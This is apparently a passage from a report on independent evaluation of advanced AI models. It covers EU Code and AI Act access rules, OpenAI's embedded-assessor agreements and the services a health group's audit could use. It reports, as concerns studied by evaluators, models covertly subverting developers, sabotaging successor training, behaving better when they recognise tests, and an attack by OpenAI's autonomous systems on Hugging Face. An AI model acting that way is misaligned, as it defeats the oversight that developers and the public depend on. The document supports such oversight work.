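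Before releasing such a model, a signatory must arrange for qualified independent evaluators to test it, and give them adequate access, information and time. Access can include, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, raw token scores, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods, though people sometimes mistake this for a fixed minimum.

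There are two exceptions. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already found acceptable. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, though it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty.

In 2025, outside evaluators got much less than 20 days. Charnock and colleagues report that they had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses in that time, because they can't build new tests or repeat failed ones. The drawback of a longer evaluation is that the developer may change the model before releasing it.

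For testing after release, the Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similar or safer models applies here too. Signatories may not train on the test prompts or replies without the evaluators' permission.

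Companies also may not retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing or publishing. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

Little of this helps the health group. The Code covers models, not the products that other companies build on them. It names four risks: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks to public health, but only those specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a muddled answer about a missed tablet is unlikely to qualify. The provider also selects the evaluators, using criteria it must publish, and the ban on retaliation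 appears to protect only those evaluators. Even they have no explicit right to log-probabilities or filter logs once the model is on sale.

### The Commission's power to test models itself

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the European Commission a stronger right of access than any private auditor has. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when documents from the provider don't settle whether it complies with the Act, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, through an API or other technical means, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. It has been able to use these powers since August 2026. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

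Under Article 92, the Commission could ask a provider for log-probabilities or for a version of the model without filters, which could solve several problems described in earlier sections. The provider couldn't refuse just because it doesn't sell that access. The article leaves the detailed arrangements, including how the Commission picks its experts, to separate implementing acts.

The health group can't invoke Article 92 itself. It could send the prompts that produced failures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but the office would decide whether to investigate. Article 92 applies to the general-purpose model, so it may not cover a fault in the health assistant's system prompt.

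### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The Code doesn't define "appropriate" access for each case, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which combine access to the model with information about it. They match each level to a phrase in the Code.

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | Phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | System prompt, list of safeguards | "Best practice" | A minor update or a low-risk model |
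| AL2 | Grey-box | Filter thresholds and error rates, sampling settings | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports, make-up of the training data | "More innovative" | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

The match is the researchers' own interpretation, and the Commission has not set these levels. If the Commission adopted it, a provider that called its new model a minor update could withhold log-probabilities and filter decisions, which auditors first get at AL2. The health group has less access than AL1 provides because it doesn't have the system prompt.

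*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade the audit rather than the access. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

An evaluator can have a high level of access and still provide a low level of assurance. For example, an evaluator with full access to a model's weights has AL3-style access, but can offer little assurance about the company if nobody can confirm that it deploys those weights.

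### Evaluators inside the company

OpenAI has used outside testers since GPT-4. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks, reviews of the company's own test methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on real tasks from their field. Across the industry, much testing of this kind has taken place shortly before release.

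Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is too late. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, points out that companies use models internally long before selling them. A misaligned model could do serious damage then, such as by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by querying the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it has been preparing to provide such evaluators itself, but its point about timing is sound, since no test of a finished product can reveal what happened during training.

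In September 2026, the heads of several AI firms promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI followed this with a document on what outside assessors should do. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the document, which names four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. Assessors would check the company's safety cases (structured arguments that it is managing the risks of a particular activity) and whether staff kept to the conditions in them. They would also test safeguards against jailbreaks with grey-box access. Companies would get time to fix problems before assessors publish, and could ask for redactions.

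On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models | Training runs, using the models' internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
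| METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with raw chains of thought |

These projects examine far more than an API customer can see, but they concern training, monitoring and misaligned behaviour. None of them is likely to reveal that a health assistant gives bad advice about medicines taken once a week.

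### Independence and control of publication

Four days before OpenAI's document appeared, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, full editorial control, and protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They also say that companies should not own the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that redactions should be temporary and protect only specific interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.

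OpenAI's agreements meet some of these conditions. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, keeps editorial control and will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

In other respects the terms are much tighter. OpenAI has to approve Transluce's staff and can ask for redactions of any non-public information, a broader category than the letter allows. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. The lab acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. (Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter in a personal capacity.)

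Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits in public as essential.

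Critics thought OpenAI had retreated from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

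Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees that it does not fulfil Altman's promise. He is more doubtful about Goodfire's project, which looks to him like contract work. That description seems fair because the assessment's main readers are the client's own researchers, even if they find it useful.

The restriction on internal-only models seems the most serious to careful outsiders, because Apollo argued for embedding evaluators mainly on the grounds that danger can arise before release. If an evaluator finds such a danger and can tell only the company and its board, the public is relying on the board to act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the company gives the findings little weight in its decisions.

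In a text-only audit, by contrast, the health group sees very little, but neither OpenAI nor any other provider has a contractual right to edit its report. The AI Evaluator Forum letter therefore treats embedded evaluation as an addition to wider access for independent researchers, not a substitute for it.

### What providers could offer outsiders

A provider could give outside auditors much more access without bringing them on site. Each of the following services would support a claim that the health group can't make from the model's replies alone.

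| Service | What the group could claim | What it still couldn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for replies the group submits | The model gives this exact advice at least once in so many replies | How often it gives the same advice in other words |
| Filter decisions on the group's own requests | How many replies the filters blocked, and which refusals came from the model | Whether the blocks were justified, unless the blocked text is included |
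| A random sample of filter logs from real use | An upper bound on the failure rate for actual patients | Failures too rare for the sample |
| A switch that turns the filters off | How much the product's safety depends on its filters | Whether the filters would withstand a new kind of attack |
| A fixed version of the whole system | Whether a failure disappeared because the system changed | How the current product behaves |

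With the switch, the group could test whether its 5,000 clean replies depended on the filters. Suppose it sends its 5,000 questions with the filters on and sees no failures, then sends them again with the filters off and sees 50. The failure rate is below 0.06 percent with the filters and probably at least 0.74 percent without them. The group could then report that the filters prevent at least nine in ten failures on its list, and that patients would be at much greater risk if the filters went down. If it saw no failures in either run, it could report that the model does well without the filters.

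Sampled logs would deal with the largest uncertainty in the previous section, where not knowing what patients ask raised the bound for real use to about 2.1 percent. If the group judged 3,000 randomly chosen replies to real patients and found no failures, the bound would be about 0.15 percent, with the same allowance for the judge's misses. The group would have to prevent the provider from choosing flattering examples. The provider could first hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete log, which would expose any later change, and the group could then pick entries at random. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal entries that the provider had left out from the start.

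A fixed version would help explain why a result changed. Suppose a prompt produced 40 failures in 200 replies in November and none in 200 replies in January. The group could send the prompt to the November version again. If it still produced failures, an update had probably solved the problem. If not, the group should look for a change in its own test. The fixed version would have to include the system prompt and filters as well as the model, so the company that runs the assistant would need to take part.

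### Security and cost

Providers have reasons to be careful with some of these services. Filter details could leak to attackers, and Charnock and colleagues also warn that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry know-how from one to another, even without meaning to.

Letting auditors switch off the filter would be risky if they were testing advice on pathogens, but the health group only wants answers to ordinary questions about tablets. The provider could keep control of the switch, run the group's 5,000 questions itself and return the replies. Sharing the filter's decisions on the group's own requests would reveal even less.

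Cost is a stronger objection to keeping fixed model versions available than to providing more replies. At the prices assumed earlier, another 5,000 replies would cost about $210, far less than the staff time needed to vet auditors, negotiate terms and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that standard terms and a single contact person would reduce that work. Fixed versions are more expensive because the provider has to keep old models running on hardware it could use for new ones. The provider could limit this cost by keeping each version for a few months, or by loading it only on agreed dates.

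*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators also need to keep some test questions private. A provider that saw the health group's questions in advance could train the model on them or adjust a filter to catch them, and the assistant would then pass without becoming safer for anyone else. The Code forbids signatories to store or analyse an outside evaluator's test runs without permission, but an ordinary customer would need to negotiate a similar promise. The group could also hold back half its questions, send them later from ordinary accounts, and check whether the assistant does equally well on both halves.
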